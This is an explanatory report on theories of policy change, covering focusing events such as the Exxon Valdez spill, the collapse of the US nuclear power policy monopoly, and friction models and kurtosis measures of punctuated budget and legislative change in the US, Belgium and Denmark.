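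Birkland attributes much of the difference to organised experts. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and structural engineers later formed their own earthquake institute. By the 1970s these specialists had allies in Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and Senator Alan Cranston of California. They could keep the subject on the agenda between earthquakes, and when one happened they already knew what they wanted. Hurricanes had no comparable coalition, and hurricane policy "simply distributes federal largess after a disaster", according to a passage of *After Disaster* that Reda quotes.

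In his MIT lecture, Birkland listed several other differences:

| | Earthquakes | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | A large professional community that pressed for a national programme | A small community with little presence before 2004 |
| Warning | None, which increases dread and the motive for prevention | Forecasts, which allow people to prepare and leave |
| Location | Several large events in one place | Fewer events, with scattered effects |
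| Ability to apply lessons | High | Lower |
| Means of prevention | Mostly engineering and technology | Mostly unpopular limits on land use |

All of these point in the same direction, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference is due to the specialists alone. Perhaps earthquake engineers succeeded because people accept a stronger building more easily than a ban on building near the beach. Hurricane Andrew, which devastated the area south of Miami in 1992, is a partial exception, and suggests that a destructive enough event can make up for some of the missing organisation. It exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and Florida responded with stricter codes, a catastrophe fund and, in 1999, a programme to reduce future losses.

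The earthquake specialists were not a mass movement. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) applies Peter May's phrase "policy without publics" to natural hazards in general, because few voters campaign for prevention. After a disaster, residents and local officials want relief and rebuilding, and relief brings politicians more credit than prevention does. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal programme for post-disaster prevention spent less than 2 per cent of the amount spent on general disaster relief. A later study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council estimated that each dollar spent on prevention saves four.

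A programme without organised supporters is also easy to abolish. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. When an earthquake struck the Seattle area in February 2001, some observers credited the project and its active local advocates with limiting the damage there. The Bush administration still ended the project that year. Birkland thinks this was fairly easy because the project had begun as an agency director's initiative, with no mandate from Congress and few local champions.

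### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The accident was sudden, and its harm was obvious. E&E News, citing the Government Accountability Office, reports that the oil spread along 1,300 miles of shoreline and killed or injured an estimated 250,000 or more seabirds and thousands of marine mammals.

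The damage was also concentrated in a place that mattered to people who had never been there. Birkland argues that the same spill in a heavily industrialised area might have seemed like more damage to an already spoiled environment. In Alaska, it produced pictures of oil-covered animals in what Americans thought of as pristine wilderness. Television showed the pictures nationwide while the oil was still spreading, so Exxon had little time to prepare its case.

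The spill fits the "uncommon" part of the definition less well. According to NOAA, the US agency responsible for the oceans, large spills were much more frequent then than now, and several others occurred while Congress was considering a response. The Exxon Valdez spill was unusual for its size and location, and the later spills may have helped focus attention by making it harder to dismiss as a single lapse.

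Exxon and its critics immediately disagreed about the cause of the spill. According to Mowl's summary of an article by Birkland and Radhika Nath, Exxon first blamed ice floes, which would have made the spill an act of God. Environmental groups replied that the company had negligently put an incompetent captain in charge of the ship. Exxon then blamed the captain, arguing that he had acted on his own and that the company was not responsible. These explanations implied different remedies, because a company can dismiss a bad captain and nobody can regulate bad luck, but negligence by an oil company is a reason for a new law.

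Congressional testimony shows mobilisation and containment quite clearly. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups testified much more often and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did appear, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. It made companies liable for more of the costs of a spill, required plans for dealing with one, and led to the gradual replacement of single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones. Chief Judge Harry Edwards later wrote in a court opinion that Congress had "responded" to the spill with the Act, which is true, but the proposal was much older than the spill. A House committee had begun hearings on oil spill liability and compensation in the mid-1970s, and the bill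 had been stalled for about fourteen years. On 16 March 1989, eight days before the accident, Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina introduced the version that became law.

In Kingdon's terms, the spill opened a window for a proposal that was already waiting. Progress was still slow, even though Democrats, Republicans, the industry and environmental groups all agreed that a law was needed, according to Mulkern's *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (2010). Both chambers had passed bills by November 1989, but they took another nine months to agree on a single text, according to *1990*, a history by Alyeska Pipeline, which operates the Alaskan oil pipeline. The final votes were unanimous. The bill had failed for so long that it is hard to believe it would have passed in 1990 without the spill, though we can't know how much the later spills contributed.

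### Is it the event or the framing?

Much of Birkland's definition can be applied before anyone knows whether an event changed policy. Anyone can check within a day or two whether the event was sudden, where the harm occurred and who knew about it first. The words "rare" and "reasonably" require more judgement, and almost any disaster that changed policy will look sudden, rare and harmful afterwards. A fair test would therefore have to identify the qualifying events before looking at what governments did next. Birkland's theory is more dependent on hindsight than the definition. He describes it as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains effects only after researchers have observed them.

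A deeper objection is that events have no political meaning until people give them one, so attention depends mainly on how an event is framed. *Scandal Potential*, a study of how the press comes to treat a controversy as a scandal, offers some support. A scandal can erupt on thin evidence when the political and news environment is unfavourable to the politician, while even well-supported allegations may get little attention when it is more favourable. Similarly, American newspapers wrote a great deal about police killings after the deaths of Michael Brown in 2014 and George Floyd in 2020 and much less in between, but the drop in coverage did not reflect a fall in killings.

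Birkland has moved some way towards this view. He originally assumed that an event clarifies a problem by revealing its causes, and now calls that account too mechanical. The hijackers of September 2001 carried simple weapons through airport security and got into cockpits through doors that didn't lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but people in aviation also used the attacks to promote years-old ideas, such as better bomb detection and tighter control of airport staff. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks, contained many powers that conservatives had long wanted. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004.

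The shooting at Columbine High School in 1999 led to an even wider argument. People blamed guns, video games, music, careless parents and underfunded schools. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found much the same range of explanations in the news and in Congress, but Congress legislated on very few of them. It increased criminal penalties and paid for school security and violence prevention, largely because the Constitution and the politics of gun control ruled out most of the alternatives. Birkland now expects an event to bring more causes and solutions into discussion at first, and people to drop some of them as they realise which are unaffordable, unpopular or illegal.

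Framing still probably doesn't explain everything. Environmental groups could call oil companies negligent throughout the 1980s, but Congress didn't pass the bill until a tanker had covered part of the Alaskan coast in oil. Exxon also couldn't deny that the oil was there. The study of scandals is about allegations, where people may disagree about whether anything wrong happened, so context has more influence. Similarly, an industry has more freedom to interpret an accident that causes no visible damage. Supporters of nuclear power could present the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as proof that the safety systems worked.

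## Why does policy stay still and then jump?

Nuclear power in the United States is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples of how a policy can stay much the same for twenty years and then change a great deal. In their account, its decline began about ten years before a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, though people often date the decline from that day. By the time of the accident, the industry had already lost most of its political protection.

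### How a policy monopoly lasts

A policy monopoly combines a venue with an image. A *venue* is an institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as a committee, agency or court. An *image* is the accepted way of describing a policy, and it mixes facts with emotional appeal. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a successful monopoly's image usually connects it to a core political value and is simple enough to explain to the public.

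The venue and the image help keep each other in place. As long as people see nuclear power as a matter of technical progress, leaving decisions to engineers and the officials who work with them seems sensible. And as long as those people make the decisions, few others with authority have reason to describe nuclear power differently. Cairney (2011) adds, in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, that insiders often present an issue as already solved, dull or too technical for anyone else. They also tend to keep their disagreements private, because a public argument would bring in more people and reduce the influence of everyone already involved.

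Such a system resists pressure the way a thermostat resists temperature changes. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, call this *negative feedback*. If an agency drifts too far from what Congress wants, Congress pulls it back, and if one lobby gains too much, its rivals organise against it. The rules about who may take part also make it easy to dismiss a critic as uninformed or irresponsible. Policy still changes, but mostly through small adjustments that insiders negotiate.

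Many policy monopolies begin when the public becomes excited about a new technology and the government creates institutions to promote it. Attention then moves elsewhere, leaving specialists in charge of institutions that can outlast the enthusiasm by decades.

### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

The nuclear monopoly was unusually complete. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction over bills on civilian and military nuclear power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to legislate. It also had exclusive access to the information behind its decisions and deliberated largely in secret. A member of Congress who wanted to challenge nuclear policy had nowhere else to go and little information to use.

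The committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency with two jobs that could easily conflict. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates reactor safety, a 1954 law made the older commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. That agency was supposed to protect the public without imposing requirements so strict that they held back the industry.

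*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) describes Americans in 1955 as convinced that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised jobs, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. Some of these advantages were real, but public discussion focused on them and left out the dangers. When nuclear power's image later reversed, discussion focused on the dangers instead. Baumgartner and Jones found no period in which public debate fully covered both sides.

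Opposition grew from the late 1960s, as environmental groups, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised concerns about safety. The scientists were especially damaging to a monopoly that relied on expertise, because supporters could no longer say that only uninformed people objected. Critics made their case at public hearings on reactor licences and at the commission's public hearing on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to remove heat from a reactor if it loses its normal cooling water. The hearing on cooling systems took up six months of sessions between January 1972 and July 1973.

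They soon had other venues. A 1969 environmental law gave groups better access to the courts, and judges applied it to the commission's licensing decisions, including some it had already made. State and local governments used planning laws to delay construction. More congressional committees took up the subject, and their hearings became more critical. Negative press articles began to outnumber positive ones during the 1970s.

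Congress dismantled the monopoly's own institutions before the end of the decade. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. In 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among other committees.

Orders for new reactors had also collapsed, from a peak of 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

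Critics were not responsible for all of this. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and according to Time the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled, partly because of inflation. But the critics' success also caused some of the industry's financial trouble. Tighter regulation added to the cost, and safety and environmental concerns helped lengthen the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve.

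Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give the accident a much larger role, arguing that it turned public opinion against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the reactor fleet. But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors the year before, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. The accident may still have prevented orders from recovering. The argument is stronger for reactors already on order, because 60 per cent of the cancellations came after the accident. However, the totals don't show how many of those later cancellations would have happened anyway, given the industry's rising costs.

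Criticism of nuclear power was clearly growing before Three Mile Island. Cairney's chapter describes the accident as reinforcing an image that critics had already established. Ten years earlier, one committee and one agency, both friendly to the industry, would have had authority over a similar accident. By 1979, courts, states and several committees were ready to act on one.

### Why one success leads to another

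Baumgartner and Jones explain the speed of such a collapse by *positive feedback*, in which a change makes further change more likely. As a policy's image worsens, institutions that had left the policy alone begin to claim authority over it. If these institutions are hostile, they damage the image further, which attracts more politicians and agencies. The separation of powers in the United States normally makes change difficult, but during this process it gives critics many places to seek it. If they lose in Congress, they may win in a state legislature or a court.

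One cause of positive feedback is a shift of attention. Nuclear power affects electricity prices, jobs, air quality, safety and much else, and a busy politician will judge it mainly on one or two of these. She may support it while she is thinking about prices, then oppose it after a colleague persuades her to think about safety, even if her opinion about prices hasn't changed. Baumgartner and Jones argue that most of the "new" information in political debates is old information that has become more prominent or reached a different group of people.

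Politicians also imitate each other. They have limited time and prefer to spend it on issues where they might achieve something, so a politician has good reason to ignore an issue that interests nobody else, however serious she thinks it is. Once others prepare to act, her chance of success goes up and she joins them, which improves the odds for the next person. Attention to an issue can therefore rise quickly without anyone having changed their mind about how bad the problem is.

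This suggests another reason why Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires the public and policymakers to learn of it at about the same time. A politician who sees a disaster on television knows that her colleagues have seen it too and may be about to act. A confidential report with the same facts would not tell her that. Baumgartner and Jones found that such events often energise one side and discourage the other, citing gun control after the Columbine shooting. Supporters of gun control gained only a temporary advantage, and Congress did not adopt major controls.

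Positive feedback makes it hard to say what started a change. Before the late 1960s, federal involvement in fighting crime was fairly modest. Then, while riots broke out in many cities, three kinds of attention to crime rose together: press coverage, congressional hearings, and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime itself was rising, but Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which kind of attention was the main cause, because each reinforced the others.

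A "jump" in this theory may still take years. The nuclear monopoly took about a decade to fall apart, and American pesticide policy changed at a similar pace. Two large campaigns to eradicate insects failed badly in 1957, and in 1959 the government banned the sale of a crop contaminated with pesticide. But environmental groups didn't have support in Congress, the courts and federal and state agencies until the late 1960s, when regulation increased sharply. These changes were fast compared with the decades of stability before them, but a decade is a long time for an urgent problem to wait.

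Positive feedback eventually stops because attention moves on. Governments tend to create or reorganise agencies while an issue is prominent, and these agencies often keep working after the public has lost interest and may in time become the next policy monopoly.

### Many indicators or one

Baumgartner and Jones developed this account from a small number of issues, several of which they knew had changed dramatically. A sceptic could say that they found the pattern because they chose cases that had it. Their 2005 model of policy choice is more general. It starts from how decision-makers use information and does not depend on a policy monopoly.

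The older theory that Jones and Baumgartner wanted to replace is *incrementalism*, in which officials start from last year's policy and adjust it a little. They write it as:

*P<sub>t</sub> = P<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>*

Here *P<sub>t</sub>* is policy in the current period, *P<sub>t−1</sub>* is policy in the previous period, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is a random adjustment. If many separate causes combine to produce each adjustment, the adjustments over time will follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most will be small or moderate, and very large ones will be extremely rare.

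To measure how far a set of changes departs from this shape, they use a statistic called *kurtosis*:

*kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ σ⁴*

In this formula *x* is a single change, *μ* is the average change, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the changes are spread. The fourth power gives a lot of weight to extreme values. A normal curve scores 3, and a higher score usually means more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more extreme ones than a normal curve has.

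A sensible way to use plentiful but unreliable information is to combine it. A government worried about a hostile country, for example, could look at several kinds of intelligence, give each a weight according to its relevance and reliability, and respond to the total. Jones and Baumgartner express this as:

*D<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t−1</sub> = k(w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w<sub>n</sub>I<sub>n</sub>) + error*

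The left side is the change in the decision *D* since the last period. Each *I* is an indicator, each *w* is the weight the government gives it, and *k* is a constant that converts the total into units of policy. This is called *proportional updating* because policy changes in proportion to the combined evidence.

They simulated five indicators, each made up of 10,000 random numbers, and transformed the numbers in five different ways, such as cubing them or taking logarithms, so that no indicator followed a normal curve. When they added the five with equal weights, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost the same as a normal curve's, because an extreme value in one indicator usually coincides with ordinary values in the other four, which dilute it. The general result is called the central limit theorem.

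Jones and Baumgartner think decision-makers normally fix on one indicator and neglect the rest, which they call *indicator lock*. The favoured indicator may be a statistic, a party leader's position or even a slogan such as "health care is a right". In their second simulation, they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each. Kurtosis rose to 5.65 because the other indicators no longer diluted the main indicator's extreme values, which passed almost directly into policy.

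The simulation covers only part of the argument because it keeps the weights fixed. It leaves out the large corrections that governments make when they finally take account of facts they have neglected. Elections and markets limit this neglect by penalizing people who get things wrong. Policy should be less erratic where these penalties work better.

Jones and Baumgartner slightly overstate their case when they say that only the unequal weights can have produced the result. They concede elsewhere that a decision-maker who relied on a single, normally distributed indicator would produce normally distributed decisions, although they call this "getting lucky". The extreme values come from the indicator, and the unequal weights allow them to reach the decisions. They also acknowledge that they have no theorem showing that indicator lock leads to high kurtosis in general, only simulations that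 strongly suggest it.

### What friction does to a signal

A government that understands a problem may still find it difficult to act. Jones and Baumgartner list four kinds of cost that together make up the *friction* in a political system. Cognitive costs arise when people don't realise that they need to make a decision. Information costs are those of finding out more. Decision costs are those of reaching agreement, including bargaining and getting past everyone with a veto. Transaction costs come after an agreement, when officials hold the hearings and pass the laws that put it into effect.

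Jones and Baumgartner compare three rules for how a government might respond to information about a problem. In each rule, *R* is the response (the change in policy) and *S* is the signal (the strength of the information). *β* (beta) is the benefit the system gets from the information, and in practice it sets how much policy changes for each unit of signal.

A system without friction follows the rule *R = βS*. If the signal doubles, so does the response.

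If acting has a fixed cost *C*, the rule becomes *R = βS − C*. The government ignores signals for which *βS* is less than *C*. Above that threshold, each additional unit of signal still raises the response by *β*.

In the third rule, *R = βS·C*, the cost *C* multiplies the signal and has to change with it, reducing the response to weak signals and amplifying the response to strong ones. A fixed *C* would leave the response proportional to the signal. Jones and Baumgartner reason that a weak signal seldom overcomes opposition and inattention, whereas a strong one can start a bandwagon, with people demanding more action than the evidence justifies.

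They don't know the exact form of this rule, so they represent it with a cube: *R = βS³*. The table below applies the rules to four signals. The numbers are the author's own illustration, with *β* = 1 and a fixed cost of 1.

| Signal | No friction | Fixed cost | Cube law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 27 |

Under the cube law, the government does very little about the weakest signal, but its response grows eightfold when the signal rises from 1 to 2.

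Jones and Baumgartner applied the cube law to 10,000 random signals from a normal distribution. They cubed the signals once to represent cognitive effort, and kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 36.3. They cubed the results again to represent the difficulty of getting a decision through American institutions, and kurtosis reached 977. Nearly all the final responses were tiny, and a handful were enormous. They also ran the test with weak and strong signals equally common. Kurtosis rose from 1.8 to 3.7 and then 9.7, so the effect did not depend on starting with a bell curve.

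The result depends on the shape of the rule. When Jones and Baumgartner used a square root for the cognitive stage, to represent people who overreact at first and then calm down, kurtosis fell to 2.5 and rose to only 7.5 after the institutional stage. They are more confident about the institutional stage than about how people process information, because the American constitution was designed to cause delay.

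### A steady problem and a sudden response

The cube law treats each signal separately. To include the effect of neglect over time, Jones and Baumgartner developed another simulation with the political scientist James Stimson. *C* now stands for a threshold. When the pressure on the government is above *C*, the government responds in full. When the pressure is below *C*, the government responds to only a share *λ* (lambda) of it, and the rest carries over to the next period. If *λ* is 0, the government does nothing below the threshold, and if *λ* is 1, there is no friction.

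The following example is this report's own and does not appear in the article. A problem produces a signal of 1 in every period, the threshold is 3, *λ* is 0.2 and *β* is 1. It is not entirely clear from the article's formula how much of the backlog a government deals with once the pressure passes the threshold, so this example assumes that it deals with all of it.

| Period | New signal | Backlog | Total pressure | Response | Left over |
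|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.95 | 2.95 | 0.59 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.36 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0 |

The response in the fifth period is almost six times as large as in the fourth, although the problem is no worse. Over the five periods, the responses and the signals both add up to 5, so the government eventually does as much as a frictionless one would. However, it does two-thirds of it in the last period.

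A journalist covering the fifth period would probably name whatever happened just before the response as its cause. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy change to a pile of sand. When grains drop onto it slowly and steadily, most landslides are small but a few are huge, and the grain that sets off a huge one is no different from the others. The researchers also accept that a single great shock can cause a jump. But when a fairly minor event leads to a major law, the backlog may explain more than the event does.

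Small changes to the example have large effects. If *λ* is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the total pressure levels off at 2.5 and never reaches the threshold, so the response rises gradually towards 1 without a jump. A government that makes modest adjustments quickly enough can therefore avoid the crisis. Good news can also reduce the pressure. If it changes the signal to −1 in the fourth period, the total falls to 0.95 and the build-up has to start almost from the beginning.

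If the problem grows, the jump comes sooner and is larger. With signals of 1, 2 and 4, the government responds with 0.20, 0.56 and then 6.24. An AI acceleration might look more like this, but only if the signal reaches the government. If the companies involved keep the evidence to themselves, the problem can grow without adding political pressure.

Jones and Baumgartner ran their own version for a million periods, using random signals. Kurtosis rose with the threshold and fell as the government responded to a larger share of weak signals. With a threshold of 3 and a *λ* of 0.4, kurtosis was 371. Unlike the steady signal in the example, random signals are sometimes strong enough to cross the threshold even at that *λ*. When *λ* reached 1, kurtosis fell to 3, the same as for the signals themselves.

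### Limits of the model

Jones and Baumgartner give plausible reasons for expecting a curve that starts flat and then steepens, but they did not derive it from observations of how officials behave, and they call the cube arbitrary. Indicator lock, the cube law and the threshold all produce high kurtosis, so a researcher who finds it in real decisions can't tell which of these processes was responsible, or whether it was something else.

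Alternatively, policy may jump because the problems themselves do. Jones and Baumgartner assume that the signals reaching a government add up to a roughly normal distribution, because they come from many sources. But nobody can observe that distribution directly, and the central limit theorem works poorly if a few inputs are much larger than the rest. A world war or a pandemic can outweigh everything else a government has to deal with. A government that responded in proportion to such shocks would still make many small policy changes and a few huge ones.

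The model also can't predict when a real government's response will jump, because nobody has a way of measuring the threshold, the backlog or *λ* outside the example. The fifth-period jump is predictable in the example only because all three are known. An analyst who had only the first four responses, 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, would see steady but slowing growth and might forecast about 0.67 for the next period. The actual response would be five times as large. A long record of small adjustments is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be small.

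The threshold model also omits positive feedback, which was central to the collapse of the nuclear monopoly. In the model, once pressure exceeds the threshold, the government responds in proportion, and no committees, courts or rival politicians push it further. Jones and Baumgartner found that the simulated changes were less extreme than those in actual American budgets, almost certainly, they thought, because the model leaves out positive feedback and cognitive costs. The simulation may therefore underestimate how far a government will go once it starts to act. And because *R* measures only the size of a response, the model can't predict whether the government will choose a good policy.

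The most useful prediction of the friction explanation is that hard decisions should show higher kurtosis than easy ones, even within the same government. Holding a hearing, for instance, takes much less agreement than changing a budget. The people making both kinds of decision face roughly the same wars, recessions and disasters, so a difference in kurtosis would be hard to explain by those problems alone.

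## Do budgets and laws really change in this way?

Testing this prediction requires many decisions by the same government, some easy and some hard. For *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), Jones, Sulkin and Larsen assembled 15 American datasets on share prices, elections, news coverage, congressional hearings, laws and budgets.

Their opening example is Social Security, the federal pension programme. After Congress reformed it in 1939, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for further changes, advisory commissions recommended them, and committees in both chambers held hearings. In 1941 alone, members introduced 54 bills. But Congress passed only two very minor adjustments before 1950, when it raised benefits by 77 per cent and covered far more people. After inflation, spending on the programme had grown by 3 per cent in the previous year, and it grew by 25 and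 then 37 per cent in the next two.

The friction model predicts this sort of delay and jump. A single programme has only one change a year, too few to show the shape of a distribution, so researchers pool the yearly changes of many programmes and compare the result with a normal curve.

### Reading the budget histogram

For each category of spending, researchers adjust the figures for inflation and calculate:

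*change = (this year's amount − last year's amount) ÷ last year's amount*

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, by Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, reports 3,106 such changes across 62 categories in the American record from 1947 to 2003. In a histogram of these changes, the horizontal axis shows the size of the change and the height of each bar shows how many changes were that size. Social Security's 3 per cent change falls among the tall bars in the middle, and its 37 per cent change far to the right.

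Real budget changes have a much taller peak near zero than a normal curve with the same standard deviation, with fewer moderate changes on either side and more extreme ones. Their kurtosis is 66, compared with 3 for the normal curve. A kurtosis of 66 requires at least one change more than eight standard deviations from the average. On a normal curve, a change of even five or more standard deviations would occur about once in 1.7 million changes.

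The right-hand tail is longer than the left, partly because a budget can't fall by more than 100 per cent but can grow by any amount. But Jones and colleagues found a similar difference in hearings and laws, where the left-hand tail ended before it reached a 100 per cent fall. They concluded that governments rush into new areas and withdraw from old ones more cautiously.

### Are hard decisions more erratic?

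Jones and colleagues ranked their data in advance by how hard it is to reach a decision. Someone who buys shares needs almost nobody's agreement, and a newspaper can change subject fairly easily. A committee has to do some planning to hold a hearing. An executive order involves one branch of government, while a law needs both chambers and the president. They ranked budgets hardest because budgets face the same obstacles as laws and also depend on routines that officials are slow to change.

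The table follows that ranking, from easiest decisions to hardest. For elections, the researchers measured the swing in the vote from one election to the next. For news, hearings, orders and laws, they measured changes in each topic's share of the total. If health rose from 10 to 12 per cent of all hearings, for example, they recorded a change of 20 per cent.

| Data | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Share prices (daily) | 7.6 |
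| Presidential elections | 5.9 |
| Senate elections | 4.5 |
| House elections | 3.7 |
| New York Times stories | 10.2 |
| House hearings | 29.3 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 |
| Laws | 23.8 |
| Total federal spending, 1800–1994 | 59.6 |
| Federal budget by category, 1947–2000 | 85.3 |

Every score is above 3, and the budgets score far higher than anything else. But executive orders score about the same as newspaper stories, and laws score slightly lower than hearings, although under the theory they should score higher.

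Jones and colleagues trusted a second test more, which fitted curves to the tails of each distribution. As they had predicted, laws had longer tails than hearings on this test. However, they acknowledge that the number they used to compare the tails depends on the units of measurement, so a longer tail may mean only that the changes were larger overall. There were also fewer laws than hearings, so one or two extra laws could cause a large percentage change.

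The data on laws also have a more basic limitation: they don't measure how much each law changed. The Social Security reform of 1950 counts the same as a minor amendment. The counts show how Congress divided its lawmaking among topics, whereas the budget figures show how much money it committed.

### Belgium, Denmark and other countries

American institutions are designed to make decisions unusually difficult, so the pattern might have been peculiar to the United States. Baumgartner and colleagues compared 32 series from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. The two European countries have parliamentary governments and strong parties, so one might expect them to turn demands into policy more smoothly.

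They preferred a statistic called L-kurtosis, which depends less on a few extreme values. Suppose that we repeatedly draw four changes at random and arrange each set in order from *x₁* to *x₄*. Then:

*L-kurtosis = average of [(x₄ − x₁) − 3(x₃ − x₂)] ÷ (2 × average gap between two random changes)*

The score is high when the outer two values tend to be far apart and the middle two close together. A normal curve scores about 0.12. Averaging the published scores by stage gives:

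| Country | Inputs (elections, news, protests) | Policy process (questions, hearings, bills, laws) | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The Danish average for inputs uses a score of 0.25 for radio news. The printed score is 0.025, which is assumed to be a misprint because Baumgartner and colleagues report that every series scored higher than a normal curve would.

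They conclude that friction rises steadily from one stage to the next. The evidence for budgets is strong, since they score highest by a wide margin in all three countries. The evidence for the earlier step, from inputs to the policy process, is much weaker. In the United States, the policy process is no more erratic than the inputs on this measure, although its ordinary kurtosis is higher, averaging 29 compared with 12 for the inputs. Belgium and Denmark show a small increase, but the Belgian data cover only about ten years of changes.

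Differences between countries were small compared with the gap between budgets and everything else. Other research has found the same budget pattern in France, Germany, Britain, Canada, American states and Danish local governments. In France, where the figures go back to 1820, kurtosis remained high even when researchers left out periods of war and foreign occupation. Sebők et al., in *Punctuated equilibrium and progressive friction in socialist autocracy, democracy and hybrid regimes*, found support for both punctuation and rising friction in Hungary since the Second World War, and partial support for the idea that policy is more punctuated under less democratic regimes.

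### Will hearings come before laws?

Hearings and speeches need less agreement than laws and budgets, so they should respond to a new problem sooner and more smoothly. The kurtosis scores support the idea that they change more smoothly than budgets, but not that they change more smoothly than laws. The scores can't show whether they respond sooner, because they don't include when each change happened. Cases such as Social Security, where Congress held hearings for years before it acted, provide better evidence on timing. Baumgartner and colleagues also cite a 2009 study that found that the early stages of American policymaking reflect the public's priorities better than the later ones. A rise in hearings about AI acceleration would therefore be a reasonable early sign that Congress had noticed it, but a poor basis for predicting a law.

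### Is kurtosis the right measure?

Kaplaner and Steinebach object in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* that kurtosis is a poor guide to how stable policy usually is, because it measures the tails of a distribution and values near the average contribute almost nothing. When they removed the three most extreme values from a simulated sample of 10,000, the kurtosis score fell sharply.

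L-kurtosis is more stable but can mislead in small samples. Kaplaner and Steinebach simulated a researcher who rejects the normal curve whenever the score is at least 0.05 above the normal curve's score. With samples of about 50 drawn from a true normal curve, the researcher wrongly rejected it nearly 15 per cent of the time. An error of 0.05 could easily account for the differences between elections, hearings and laws in the smaller European series, but not for budget scores of 0.46 to 0.64.

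They recommend the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unequally change is spread over time, from 0 if every year has the same amount to 1 if a single year has all of it. A statement such as "90 per cent of the change came in 10 per cent of the years" is much easier to understand than an L-kurtosis of 0.8.

*Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* proposes another alternative, fitting a bell-shaped curve with adjustable tails (a t-distribution) to the whole set of changes. Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, compared all three measures on 18,834 spending changes in the 55 counties of West Virginia. L-kurtosis and the Gini coefficient gave similar county rankings, with a correlation of 0.85. Switching from either to the t-distribution moved the average county by 14 or 15 places. The choice of measure therefore has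 a large effect on which government ranks as most erratic, but much less effect on whether budgets appear to have heavy tails at all.

There is less support for the stronger claim that budget changes follow a power law, in which the frequency of changes falls as a fixed power of their size, so enormous changes are rare but still likely enough to matter. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, re-examined about two centuries of American federal spending. He could not rule out a power law, but several other heavy-tailed curves fitted about equally well, and there were too few extreme years to choose between them.

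### Do heavy tails come from the method?

Pooling programmes can produce high kurtosis even if none of them behaves as the theory says. Suppose the changes in each programme follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent for nine programmes in ten and 20 per cent for the tenth. Each programme's changes have a kurtosis of 3. When the changes are pooled, the steady programmes form the peak and the volatile one supplies the tails, so the kurtosis rises to about 25, close to the American scores for hearings and laws.

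The same arithmetic applies if one year in ten is turbulent and the rest are calm. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) raises this objection to the assumption that the information reaching governments follows a normal curve. The usual argument for that assumption works only if the spread of the information stays constant from year to year. In the article's example, a major question in American opinion surveys, the spread changed over time, so even a proportionate response could produce heavy tails.

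Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply to the first problem that total federal spending from 1800 to 1994 is a single series, so it doesn't mix programmes, yet its L-kurtosis is 0.54. Jones and colleagues also repeated their budget analysis with broader categories and found no difference. The French results without the war years partly address the second problem, although recessions and other shocks remain in the data.

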